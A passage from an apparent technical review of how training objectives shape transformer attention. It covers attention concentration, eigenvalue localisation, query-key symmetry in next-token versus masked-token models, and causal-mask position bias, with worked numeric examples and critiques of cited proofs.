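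Tarzanagh and colleagues checked the predicted directions on small synthetic data sets. For their most realistic test, they trained a vision transformer for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. They measured how widely attention from the classification marker spread over 256 image patches using 1 / Σⱼ aⱼ², which is 256 for uniform attention and 1 when a single patch gets all of it. Attention became more concentrated during training as the query-key matrix of the last layer grew. This agrees with the theory, but larger query-key weights produce larger score gaps in almost any head, so the result is only weak evidence that the model found a max-margin direction.

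### Why concentration slows down

In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied next-token prediction with cross-entropy, training the output layer along with attention. Their model has one attention layer and no positional encoding. They assume that the input texts are very long and that the output layer learns much faster than attention. The last token is the query, and its attention to another token depends only on which two tokens they are.

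The theory divides the context into distinct tokens, which occur with only one possible next token, and common tokens, which occur with several. If texts ending in "in" continue with either "Paris" or "Rome", then "Seine" might be distinct and "the" common. At the start, all scores are zero and each word's total attention is proportional to how often it occurs. Tian and colleagues prove that the scores of distinct tokens then rise. If there is only one common token, its score falls. If there are several, their scores fall under further conditions. Intuitively, the score gradient lowers the score of a word that occurs equally often with both cities because that word is less useful than average for predicting which city comes next.

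Distinct tokens also compete with one another, and the most frequent one wins. If R is the ratio between the attention on the most frequent distinct token and on another one, then

R² − 1 = (R₀² − 1) · e²ᶻ

where R₀ is the starting ratio and z is the amount by which the leading token's score has risen. A token that occurs twice as often as its rival starts with R₀ = 2. After its score has risen by 1, it gets 4.8 times the rival's attention, and after a rise of 2, 12.8 times. Two equally frequent distinct tokens start with R₀ = 1 and keep equal shares, so attention stays spread over them.

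This competition slows down long before one token has taken everything. The reason is that the output layer learns to predict well from the mixture that attention already supplies, which leaves little error to drive the scores. The three-token example shows the effect. If the output layer had first multiplied the values by ten, uniform attention would already give an output of 6.67 and a loss of 0.0013. A's score would then rise by 0.03 in the first update, compared with 0.75 before. Tian and colleagues place the slowdown at roughly

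t₀ = 2K ln M / η_Y

training steps, where K is the number of possible next tokens, M the vocabulary size and η_Y the learning rate of the output layer. With K = 10, M = 1,000 and η_Y = 1, this is about 138 steps. Attention continues to concentrate afterwards, but so slowly that it looks frozen.

Raising the output layer's learning rate, η_Y, should therefore leave attention more diffuse if the attention layer's rate stays the same. Raising both rates together should make attention more concentrated. Tian and colleagues confirmed the first prediction on synthetic data with two possible next tokens and a vocabulary of 30. When they raised η_Y from 1 to 10, training converged faster and the final attention was less concentrated. In a larger synthetic test, attention entropy rose with η_Y only once η_Y was more than about twice the attention layer's rate, which fits the assumption that the output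 layer learns faster.

These results are for stochastic gradient descent. When Tian and colleagues switched to Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, different learning rates led attention to different subsets of the distinct tokens. The theory doesn't explain this. They also used stochastic gradient descent to train models with one and three layers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention in the first layer became concentrated and then barely changed. This follows the general course the theory predicts, now in real text, but the controlled tests of its learning-rate predictions used synthetic data.

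The amount of training data also affects how much attention a word receives. In a small corpus, a word may seem distinct only because it happened to occur with a single continuation. Tian and colleagues expect such words to prove common in a larger corpus and so receive less attention.

*Scan and Snap* analyses a model without positional encoding, so it can explain concentrated attention but not a preference for nearby tokens. Muşat and colleagues included positions in a simplified two-layer model that learned to match items with labels. They trained it with squared error, starting from weights of zero. With this setup and symmetrically distributed data, they prove that training moves the weights in only 19 directions, however many parameters the model has. Three of these directions grew large and together formed an induction head. The first layer learned to attend to nearby tokens because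 the second layer depended on its output.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only those three directions to change, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster. They also prove that the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make formation take about four times as long. The factor aⱼ in the score gradient may contribute, because uniform attention over a longer context gives the right token a smaller initial weight.

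### Selective induction heads

An ordinary induction head finds its target by matching tokens. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) designed a task in which the model must instead infer from the text how far back to attend. Each sequence has a fixed lag, such as 1, 2 or 3, that differs between sequences. With a lag of 3, every token depends only on the token three positions earlier.

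The paper describes a three-layer solution. The first layer looks at the tokens at every possible lag and weights them by how likely each is to lead to the current token. The second layer averages this evidence over the past. The third layer compares the averages and attends to the token at the best-supported lag. To predict token 11 with a lag of 3, for example, it copies token 8. The third layer's weights on the candidates are

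wₖ = exp(β eₖ) / Σₘ exp(β eₘ)

where eₖ is the average evidence for lag k and β controls how sharply the layer chooses. With evidence of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 at β = 1, and 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at β = 10. At β = 100, the value in the hand-built version, the first lag gets practically everything.

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained three-layer models from scratch, with cross-entropy, the Adam optimiser and no weight decay. These models learned large values of β, so their third layer put nearly all its attention on a single token. They predicted about as well as the hand-built version, and the attention maps of their first and third layers nearly matched those of the hand-built version. The second layer differed somewhat, since the evidence can be combined in several equally good ways. Two-layer models failed at the task, and adding a fourth layer did not improve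 results.

In this solution, one objective produces both kinds of attention. The second layer has to spread its weight widely because every past token adds some evidence about the lag. The third has to select among lags, but the best possible prediction weights each lag by its probability given the text so far, so the layer's attention should be mixed in short sequences and approach a single lag as evidence builds up. On short sequences with two possible lags, the trained models came closer to this ideal mixture than to a strict choice of the most likely lag. D'Angelo and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens from an alphabet of five, so their results show that training can produce such a mechanism, but not how common it is in models of natural language.

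### A different meaning of "localised"

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, look for the cause in the query-key matrix. Unlike the usual definitions of localised attention, theirs is based on which tokens can pass a learning signal through softmax, and it does not directly measure how concentrated the attention weights are.

They replace softmax with straight-line pieces. For a text of T tokens with scores sᵢ and average score s̄, the approximate attention weight is

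(1 + sᵢ − s̄) / T, cut off at 0 and 1

Token i contributes to the gradient only when its score lies between the cut-offs, because the weight is constant outside them. The signal propagation probability is the probability that a token's score lies in this range. Bao and colleagues describe attention as localised when only a few tokens have a signal propagation probability well above zero.

They then connect this to the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix, which they assume to be symmetric. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in one particular direction. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the score of two tokens is simply their similarity, with every direction counting the same. Three invented sets of four eigenvalues show the quantities that matter:

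| Eigenvalues | Sum | Sum of squares | Variance | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

In the analysis, each token vector is the previous one plus a random step, so later tokens tend to resemble the last token more. A positive sum of eigenvalues then gives later tokens higher scores. If the sum is large compared with the scaling factor in the attention formula (usually √d, where d is the vector dimension) and each eigenvalue is small, only tokens in a band near the middle of the text fall between the cut-offs. When the sum is five times the scaling factor, the band runs from 50% to 70% of the way through the text. Attention localises in this sense when the eigenvalues cluster around a non-zero mean, as in the first row. A sum of zero gives all positions similar probabilities.

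Tokens after the band exceed the upper cut-off, so the approximation gives each of them a weight of 1 and no learning signal. Under this definition, the tokens with the most attention therefore don't count as localised. The approximate weights also no longer add up to 1, so they are a poor guide to the weights a real softmax would produce from the same scores.

### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

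Bao and colleagues use the eigenvalues to connect two ways attention can fail. One is rank collapse, where repeated mixing makes all token vectors the same. If two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to the other, one layer brings them to 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference shrinks from 1 to 0.2, and two more layers reduce it to 0.04 and then 0.008. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that stacks of attention layers converge in this way if they have no feed-forward steps and no skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Ordinary transformers have both, and these counteract the tendency to collapse.

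Entropy collapse is the opposite problem, in which attention becomes too concentrated. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and, according to a summary by Bao and colleagues, observed that training tends to plateau when attention entropy is low. This may be because the gradient of a token's score is proportional to the token's attention weight. Suppose the head in the three-token example has put 0.98 of its attention on C, the misleading token, and 0.01 each on A and B. Its loss is 1.28, three times the loss with uniform attention, but A's score rises by only 0.11 in the next update, compared with 0.75 from the uniform start. A head that concentrates too early on the wrong token therefore takes a long time to recover.

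The remedy that Zhai and colleagues proposed, spectral reparameterisation, controls how fast the weights can sharpen attention. It replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = γW / σ(W)

where σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector and γ is a learned number. The norm of the new matrix is exactly |γ|, so the matrix can change direction freely while one number sets its overall strength. Large query and key matrices are what allow large score gaps, so keeping γ moderate keeps the entropy from falling too far. A link between low entropy and stalled training could also arise because some third factor, such as a high learning rate, causes both. An intervention on the weights is therefore better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

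Bao and colleagues argue that narrowing the spread of the query-key matrix's eigenvalues helps with both failures, even though the two seem to require opposite remedies. A larger matrix slows rank collapse, and a smaller one prevents entropy collapse. The eigenvalues in the first two rows of the table have the same sum, but the largest is 1 in one row and 4 in the other. The matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 1 can't produce such extreme scores in any single direction, which helps keep entropy high, and the non-zero sum of its eigenvalues prevents its norm from shrinking to zero.

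One step in their proof is doubtful. It uses a lower bound on attention entropy that rises and then falls as the query-key matrix grows. But a zero matrix gives every token the same score, so entropy is already at its maximum there and no valid lower bound can rise above it. The simpler argument from the largest eigenvalue doesn't need this step.

### A penalty on the eigenvalue spread

To test the idea, Bao and colleagues added two terms to the training loss in a method they call LocAteR:

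κ₁ tr(WᵀW) + κ₂ (tr(W) − 1)²

Here W is the query-key matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The first term keeps the eigenvalues of W small, and the second pulls their sum towards 1. They trained a model with one layer, one head and 128-dimensional vectors on WikiText-2 for 50,000 updates. They fixed κ₁ at 100 and varied κ₂ from 0 to 1.

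Stronger settings of κ₂ tended to give smaller eigenvalues, higher attention entropy and better perplexity. At κ₂ = 1, a few token positions had a clearly higher signal propagation probability than the rest, which didn't happen without the penalty. Bao and colleagues describe this as more localised attention, but by the measures in the previous section attention became more diffuse, because its entropy rose. Better perplexity therefore came with more diffuse attention, so citing the paper as evidence that concentrated attention improves language models would reverse its result.

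The match with the theory is also loose. The localised positions didn't form the predicted band in the middle of the text, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the difference between real text and random steps. The strength of the penalty may also have contributed. At κ₂ = 1, the two terms by themselves are smallest when the eigenvalues add up to about 0.56. Dividing by √128 gives 0.05, far below the value of 2 at which the theory begins to predict a narrow band, assuming token vectors with a variance of about 1 in each direction. The prediction loss also affects the eigenvalues, so their sum may have been different in the trained model, but the penalty wasn't pushing it into the range the theory describes.

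Bao and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet explain why their form of localisation would improve a model. The better perplexity could come from the localised signal, from higher entropy or simply from smaller weights, which often help on a small data set. Separating these explanations would require a penalty that changes one of the three while the others stay the same. Bao and colleagues also report similar trends in deeper models.

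### Weight decay and low rank

Ordinary weight decay, which also influences attention sinks, penalises the query weights and key weights separately, but attention scores depend on their product, the query-key matrix. Suppose a head compares tokens along one direction with strength w = ab, where a comes from the query weights and b from the key weights. Weight decay adds a penalty of λ(a² + b²)/2. For a given w, this penalty is smallest when a and b are equal in size, and it then equals λ|w|.

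A penalty proportional to |w| pushes small strengths toward zero as hard as large ones, so it can remove a direction. Suppose one direction would ideally have a strength of 1 and another 0.05, and the prediction loss rises by half the squared distance from each ideal. With a penalty of λ|w| and λ = 0.1, the strengths become 0.9 and 0. If the decay acted on the product directly, with a penalty of λw²/2, they would be about 0.91 and 0.045, so both directions would remain. Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues used this reasoning in 2024 to argue that weight decay makes attention matrices low-rank, meaning that they compare tokens along only a few directions.

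A low-rank query-key matrix can produce either concentrated or spread-out attention, depending on its size. In the model of Tarzanagh and colleagues, a rank-one matrix can put almost all the attention on one token if it is large, but the same matrix at a hundredth of the size would give nearly uniform attention. Weight decay also limits this size, so it can stop attention from sharpening before one token receives all of it.

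Unlike weight decay, LocAteR favours query-key matrices with evenly spread eigenvalues. Among matrices whose eigenvalues add up to 4, its first term is four times as large for the eigenvalues 4, 0, 0 and 0 as for four eigenvalues of 1. Weight decay on the separate query and key weights gives both the same penalty. A model can therefore have small query-key weights with many active directions or only a few, depending on which regulariser kept them small.

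## Do next-token and masked-token training produce different attention?

Next-token and masked-token training produce measurably different query-key matrices. Whether they also produce different attention patterns is much less certain, because researchers who trained both kinds of model on the same text have mostly measured losses, task scores or weights. The objective's effect is also hard to isolate because the attention mask usually changes with it, and the causal mask used in next-token training favours early tokens even in an untrained model.

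### How one prediction changes the query-key matrix

The query-key matrix W determines the raw score between two tokens. Leaving out the scaling factor, the score is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

where xᵢ is the vector at the query's position and xⱼ the vector of the token it may attend to. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, worked out how each prediction changes W. The derivative of the score with respect to W is the outer product xᵢxⱼᵀ, a matrix that holds every entry of xᵢ multiplied by every entry of xⱼ. Training therefore adds up many such matrices:

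change in W ∝ Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ

The number βᵢⱼ depends on how much token j helps correct the error in predicting token i. Each outer product has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

For a query vector (1, 2) and a context vector (3, 1), the outer product has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The first column is longer because the context vector's first entry is larger, and the second row is longer because the query vector's second entry is larger. Swapping the two tokens gives the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). If both predictions count equally, the two matrices add up to a symmetric matrix with rows (6, 7) and (7, 4), so the score is the same whichever token is the query.

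Bidirectional training can use each token in a pair to predict the other. Next-token training can only use the earlier token to predict the later one, because the later token is never available when the model predicts the earlier one. Saponati and colleagues' argument that bidirectional training makes W more symmetric rests mainly on this difference.

The argument assumes that two tokens help to predict each other about equally. "Francisco" is strong evidence for a preceding "San", but "San" is weaker evidence for a following "Francisco", because "Diego" or "Jose" could also follow. If the two coefficients were 1 and 0.6, the update would be mostly symmetric, with a weight of 1.6 on the symmetric part and 0.4 on the antisymmetric part.

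Ordinary masked-token training also differs from the ideal case, in which the model predicts every token from all the others. When training hides 15% of a text, a single masking covers both directions only for pairs in which both words are hidden. These pairs account for about 15% of the terms, and neither word is in the model's input. For other pairs, the opposite direction occurs only when a different masking hides the other word. Even then, the query in the first layer comes from a mask symbol, not from the hidden word. Symmetry can still build up over many maskings, but less directly than in the simple example.

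The derivation also leaves out softmax. Including it keeps the outer products but changes βᵢⱼ to aᵢⱼ(uⱼ − ūᵢ), the attention weight times the token's usefulness relative to the average. These coefficients sum to zero for each query and depend on which other tokens the query can attend to, so two tokens that are equally useful to each other can get unequal coefficients.

### The argument for large columns

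For next-token training, Saponati and colleagues predict that a few columns of W grow much larger than the rest. In a text of N tokens, the token at position k is context for predicting the N − k tokens after it, and is itself predicted from the k − 1 tokens before it. The second of ten tokens, for example, is context for eight predictions but is predicted from only one token. Words that tend to come early therefore serve more often as context, and Saponati and colleagues argue that this makes columns grow faster than rows.

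The printed proof doesn't support that conclusion. The squared lengths of the columns and of the rows add up to the same total, because each sum includes every entry once, so columns can't grow more overall. The proof compares the columns only with rows whose entries vary less than average. Suppose the query vectors have variances of 4 and 1 in their two coordinates, and the context vector has a variance of 1 in both. The expected squared lengths are then proportional to 5 and 5 for the columns, and 8 and 2 for the rows. Both columns are longer than the second row but shorter than the first.

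The last step has the same problem. The argument shows that row lengths vary more than column lengths, which by its lemma would imply more very long rows, but the stated conclusion is that very long columns are more common. The case for column dominance therefore depends on measurements of trained models.

### Symmetry and directionality scores

To measure symmetry, Saponati and colleagues split W into a symmetric part, Wₛ = (W + Wᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, Wₙ = (W − Wᵀ)/2. The symmetry score compares their sizes:

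s = (‖Wₛ‖² − ‖Wₙ‖²) / ‖W‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, which would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2 instead of the stated maximum of 1. The extra factor changes the scale but not the ranking of models.

The single outer product in the example scores 0.5. The score of any single outer product is the squared cosine of the angle between its two token vectors, so two similar tokens give a nearly symmetric update even in next-token training.

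The directionality score compares unusually long rows with unusually long columns:

d = (r − c) / (r + c)

Here r is the total length of all rows that exceed the average row length by a chosen number of standard deviations, and c is the same total for columns. If the long rows add up to 2 and the long columns to 8, the score is −0.6. Negative scores mean that columns dominate, so the "high directionality" of next-token models corresponds to strongly negative scores. A matrix with no long rows scores −1 whether it has one long column or fifty.

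Directionality also depends on the coordinates the model uses for its token vectors. Rotating all the vectors and adjusting W to match leaves every attention score unchanged, but can spread one long column of W over many shorter ones. The symmetry score is unaffected by such a rotation, so it is the more reliable of the two measures.

### Scores in published models

Saponati and colleagues computed both scores for dozens of published models, taking the median over the layers. A selection shows the general pattern and its exceptions:

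| Model | Objective | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | masked tokens | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | masked tokens | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked tokens | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | masked tokens | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-1 | next token | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | next token | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Llama-2-70B | next token | 0.02 | −0.24 |
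| Mistral-7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

BERT-base's score of 0.51 means that the symmetric part makes up about 75% of its matrix's squared size, compared with 57% or 58% for GPT-2. Most masked-token models in the full list score above 0.4, and no next-token model exceeds 0.19. Models for images and audio show a similar difference.

ModernBERT, a masked-token model from 2024, is an exception. It scores 0.18, about the same as GPT2-medium at 0.17 and DistilGPT2 at 0.19. It differs from BERT in architecture and training data, and it uses rotary encoding, which represents position by rotating queries and keys. The matrix W leaves out these rotations, so it determines less of the attention score than it does in BERT.

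Architecture may also explain some of the lowest scores. Llama-2-70B, the Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B all score between 0.00 and 0.03, and all use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys. The smaller Llama 2 models don't share keys and score 0.12 and 0.17. All of these models predict the next token, so the objective alone can't explain the lower scores.

Directionality separates the objectives less well. BERT-tiny is more column-dominated than any next-token model in the list, and GPT-1 is close to RoBERTa-base. Saponati and colleagues list Llama-3-8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01, perhaps for different versions. If so, the score can differ a lot between versions of one model.

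Some models, such as Google's T5, have both an encoder that reads the input with two-sided attention and a decoder that generates text with a causal mask. Saponati and colleagues found much more symmetry in the encoders than in the decoders, but no significant difference in directionality. Both parts of a T5 model learn from the same loss, which is computed from the decoder's predictions. This suggests that two-sided attention is at least part of the reason the encoders are more symmetric, although the two parts also process different text.

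### Training from scratch and starting with symmetry

Published models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training objective, so Saponati and colleagues also trained their own. They trained BERT's 12-layer architecture to predict either masked tokens or the next token, using the same data and optimiser for both objectives. Each run took 200,000 updates and used Wikipedia, Jigsaw (a collection of online comments) or the web corpus Red Pajama.

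The scores for symmetry and column dominance both started near zero. On all three data sets, masked-token training then led to more symmetry and next-token training to more column dominance. In the masked-token models, later layers became more symmetric than early ones and settled sooner. In the next-token models, some middle layers became strongly antisymmetric. The comparison rules out data, size and optimiser as explanations for the difference, but not the attention mask, which changed along with the objective.

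Saponati and colleagues then tested whether symmetry helps masked-token training. They gave each layer identical query and key weights at the start, which makes W symmetric, and left training free to change them. The speed-up in the results is the share of training saved in reaching the ordinary model's final loss:

| Model and data | Ordinary start, final loss | Symmetric start, final loss | Speed-up |
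|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

Initialising the matrices to be symmetric lowered the final loss in five of the six cases, with smaller gains in the larger model. These matrices lost some symmetry during training but remained more symmetric than those initialised the ordinary way.

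However, besides making W symmetric, identical query and key weights make a token's query and key the same vector, so every token begins with a high score for itself and for similar tokens. By a rough calculation with BERT's usual starting weights, a token's attention weight on itself is about eleven times its weight on an unrelated token. The benefit could come from this initial preference rather than from symmetry. Trockman and Kolter reported in 2023 that starting W close to the identity matrix, which has the same effect, improved image classification. Saponati and colleagues treat that result as a special case of symmetry, but it fits either explanation. Starting from a symmetric W that doesn't favour similar tokens would distinguish the two.

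### Symmetric weights and localised attention

A symmetric W can produce concentrated or diffuse attention. Multiplying W by a constant leaves its symmetry and directionality scores unchanged but scales every gap between attention scores. As in the earlier softmax examples, larger gaps concentrate attention and smaller ones spread it.

Symmetric scores do not give symmetric attention weights either, because softmax is applied to each query separately. For example, suppose a sequence has three tokens, and the scores are 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 0 everywhere else. A's attention weight on B is then 0.79, but B's weight on A is only 0.47, because B's attention is divided mainly between A and C.

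The symmetry of a head's matrix doesn't determine how far away the head attends either. A matrix could give very high scores to adjacent positions in both directions. With two-sided attention, each query would then split its weight evenly between the previous and next tokens, giving an entropy of 0.69 nats. With a causal mask, the same matrix would produce a previous-token head with an entropy close to 0. A matrix that gives high scores only to the previous position also produces a previous-token head, but its symmetry score is 0. Other symmetric matrices could match identical words at any distance.

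Saponati and colleagues also compute W for a whole layer by adding up its heads' matrices. If one head links adjectives to nouns and another links nouns to adjectives, the sum could be symmetric even though neither head's matrix is. No head uses this sum to compute its attention.

Column dominance is somewhat closer to localisation. If one column has a large norm, a token with a large entry in the matching coordinate can get high scores from many different queries, as an attention sink does. Depending on the sign, it can instead get very low scores, so only the attention weights can show which has happened.

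### Position bias from the causal mask

The causal mask favours early tokens even before training. Xinyi Wu and colleagues analysed this effect in 2025 by treating the mask as a network of permitted connections between positions. Every position can receive information from the first token, directly or through the tokens in between, but the last token cannot pass information to any other position. Early tokens therefore gain influence over many layers.

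A text of four tokens is enough to show this. Suppose every head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see, and leave out skip connections and feed-forward steps. Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers gives the share of each original token in the final vector at position 4:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, 1 layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
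| Causal mask, 2 layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Causal mask, 3 layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Two-sided attention, any number of layers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second layer, the vector at position 2 already contains half of token 1, and the vector at position 3 contains a third of it, so attending evenly to these vectors gives token 1 additional influence. Skip connections slow this drift toward token 1 but don't reverse it as long as attention stays uniform.

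The attention weights are diffuse in every layer of this example. The bias lies in how information accumulates across layers, so measuring attention entropy or attention distance in a single layer would not reveal it.

Wu and colleagues found that position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this drift. If each score falls by 1 per position of distance, token 1 makes up only 0.03 of the vector at position 4 after one layer, 0.10 after two and 0.19 after three. The first token's influence still grows with depth, even though every layer strongly favours nearby tokens.

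None of this depends on what the model predicts. A masked-token model with one-sided attention would start with the same bias, while a masked diffusion model with two-sided attention would not. If an ordinary next-token model relies more than BERT on the beginning of a text, the attention mask alone could explain the difference.

### Learning to use distant tokens

A preference for nearby information can also show up in how fast a model learns. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built artificial languages in which the nearest symbols are useless for prediction. They call a language k-antilocal if

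I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k

Here W is the next symbol, not the query-key matrix, and Cₙ is the n symbols before it. I is their mutual information, which is zero when knowing Cₙ doesn't change the probabilities of the next symbol.

The languages use six letters, a to f, in groups of three. The first letter of each group is random, and a rule determines the other two. One rule might move one letter forward and then two, returning to a after f, which allows groups such as "abd" and "fac". Another might move three letters and then one, which allows "cfa" and "ade". The control language joins a string from each rule end to end, as in "abdfaccfaade". The antilocal language alternates their letters, as in "acbfdafaadce". To predict the third letter, b, a model needs the first letter, a. The c between them belongs to the other string and doesn't help.

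With two strings, the nearest useful letter is two positions back, so the language is 1-antilocal. McInnerney and colleagues used up to nine strings, so the nearest useful letter was up to nine positions back. Each antilocal sentence contains the same letters as its control and is equally predictable overall. Within a language, all dependencies between successive letters of a group also have the same length, whereas ordinary text has many more short dependencies than long ones.

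For each language, they trained GPT-2 small from three random initialisations on 80,000 sentences of about 1,000 tokens each. Every 100 training steps, they measured the cross-entropy on new sentences. The lowest possible value is about 0.60, because a third of the letters are random. GPT-2 came within 1% of this minimum on every language but took longer on the antilocal ones, and the delay tended to grow with k. Its loss on the antilocal languages, but not on the controls, stayed for long periods at ln 6 (about 1.79), the level of random guessing.

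McInnerney and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 to predict masked letters, and it learned the antilocal languages about as fast as their controls. Both took longer to learn as k increased, probably because larger values of k involve more rules. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the preference for nearby information may depend on next-token prediction.

Their comparison can't establish this because the models' architectures and tasks also differ. GPT-2 adds position information to its token vectors before the first layer, whereas DeBERTa keeps the two separate and uses both in its attention scores. BERT and RoBERTa, whose position encoding is closer to GPT-2's, never did better than guessing on these languages. McInnerney and colleagues suspect that attention was initially almost uniform, so every token received nearly the same mixture of the whole text. Success among these masked-token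 models therefore depended on architecture. The masked-token task also differs from next-token prediction because a masked letter can usually be predicted from either of the other two letters in its group, whether they come before or after it.

The experiment measures learning speed, not attention weights. GPT-2 eventually solved the hardest language, which requires moving information across nine positions, so it learned to use more distant tokens despite its initial difficulty. The delay might come from attention that starts too close to the query, from slow learning of position information, or from the way the strings cross. Recording attention distance during the long period of guessing would help distinguish these explanations.

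### Similarities within each group of models

Different models trained with the same type of objective can distribute attention similarly. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared six next-token models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and six masked-token models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA families. Heads and layers don't correspond between such models, so the researchers combined attention across each whole model.

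They started from attention rollout, which multiplies the average attention matrices of successive layers and adds the identity matrix I to each to represent the skip connection. For two layers with matrices A₁ and A₂, this gives

(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + (A₁ + A₂) + A₂A₁

The terms differ in how many attention steps information passes through. The first-order map averages the attention of all layers, the second-order map averages all paths with two attention steps, and so on.

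Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise 1,000 sentences from the maps of four models, then tested it on a model from a family it had not seen. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. For Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified 52.6% of the sentences from first-order maps and 76.5% from third-order maps. For ELECTRA-base, the figures were 95.2% and 58.1%. The similarity between models' maps disappeared when they disturbed the trained weights, so the attention mask and tokeniser alone can't explain it.

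They tested classifiers trained on next-token models only on other next-token models, and did the same for masked-token models. The results show that attention can be similar despite differences in architecture and data, but not whether it would be just as similar between a next-token and a masked-token model.

In another test, Liang and colleagues trained a small network to recover the grammatical structure of a sentence from its first-order map alone. The network linked more than 80% of words to the correct governing word for each masked-token model, but a little over 60% for the next-token models. One likely reason is the causal mask, which removes all attention from earlier to later words. The next-token models were also much larger and used different tokenisers, so the test doesn't show that the objective caused the gap.

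These maps are poorly suited to measuring concentration. Before comparing them, Liang and colleagues set to zero every weight more than three standard deviations above its row's average. If one token in a row of 50 held all the weight, the cut-off would be 0.44, and the procedure would remove the row's only connection. The similarity is therefore between maps without their most extreme weights, including many attention sinks.

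### Controlled comparisons without attention measurements

Few studies train language models with each objective on the same data and report attention entropy or distance, and the large controlled comparisons report neither.

In *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*, Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022) trained 12-layer models on the same 1.9 million sentences from the European Parliament. At every update, they multiplied each parameter's gradient by the change in that parameter, which approximates how much the parameter changed the loss. For example, if the gradient is −0.5 and the parameter rises by 0.1, its contribution is −0.05, meaning it lowered the loss by about 0.05.

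In the masked-token model, the attention parameters that lowered the loss most were in the last layers and, to some extent, the first two. In the next-token model, the attention contributions were spread more evenly across layers, with the largest in layer 1 and layers 6 to 10. In both models, the feed-forward parameters contributed far more than the attention parameters. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objective, but the two models also used different attention masks. Their method measures how much each layer lowered the loss, so it doesn't show which tokens the layers attended to.

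Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) compared the two objectives on a much larger scale in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, keeping the architecture and the order of the training texts the same for both objectives. The full runs used 100 billion tokens. Masked-token training generally gave better results in text classification, search and question answering. Next-token training did better early in training and remained competitive at labelling individual words.

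Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained existing models with 610 million parameters for another 22,000 steps on masked tokens with two-sided attention. In most types of task, the models that had started with next-token prediction then matched or outperformed those trained only on masked tokens. Next-token training evidently doesn't prevent a model from later using two-sided attention. The models that switched objectives may have replaced their old attention patterns, or kept them and added connections to later words, but task scores don't show which.

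Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues published their models, so other researchers could measure attention before and after the switch. Artetxe and colleagues trained both next-token and masked-token models with one-sided attention. Researchers could compare attention entropy and distance in those models to separate the effect of the objective from that of the mask.

Park and colleagues made this kind of comparison earlier, in 2023, with image transformers. They compared models trained to restore hidden parts of an image with models trained by contrastive learning, which brings together the representations of two altered versions of the same image. The study measured attention directly, and both kinds of model used two-sided attention, so no causal mask affected the comparison. Contrastive learning produced longer attention distances, especially in later layers, and its heads attended to nearly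 the same regions whatever the query. Training to restore hidden parts produced more local attention that varied more between queries. The two methods also prepare images differently, so the objective wasn't the only difference. The result doesn't carry over to text, where the alternative to masking is next-token prediction, not contrastive learning.

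## How does attention differ in diffusion language models?

Masked diffusion models attend in both directions, like BERT, and train with a varying masking rate. A small matched experiment shows which heads form under these conditions. Most other evidence comes from a few large released models, which differ in much more than their objective.

### Induction in both directions

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained next-token models and masked diffusion models with the same architecture, text and optimiser, so that only the objective and the attention mask differed. The models had one, two or three layers with 16 attention heads each and no feed-forward steps, which makes it easier to trace what each head does. Catruna and Radoi trained each design from three random starting points.

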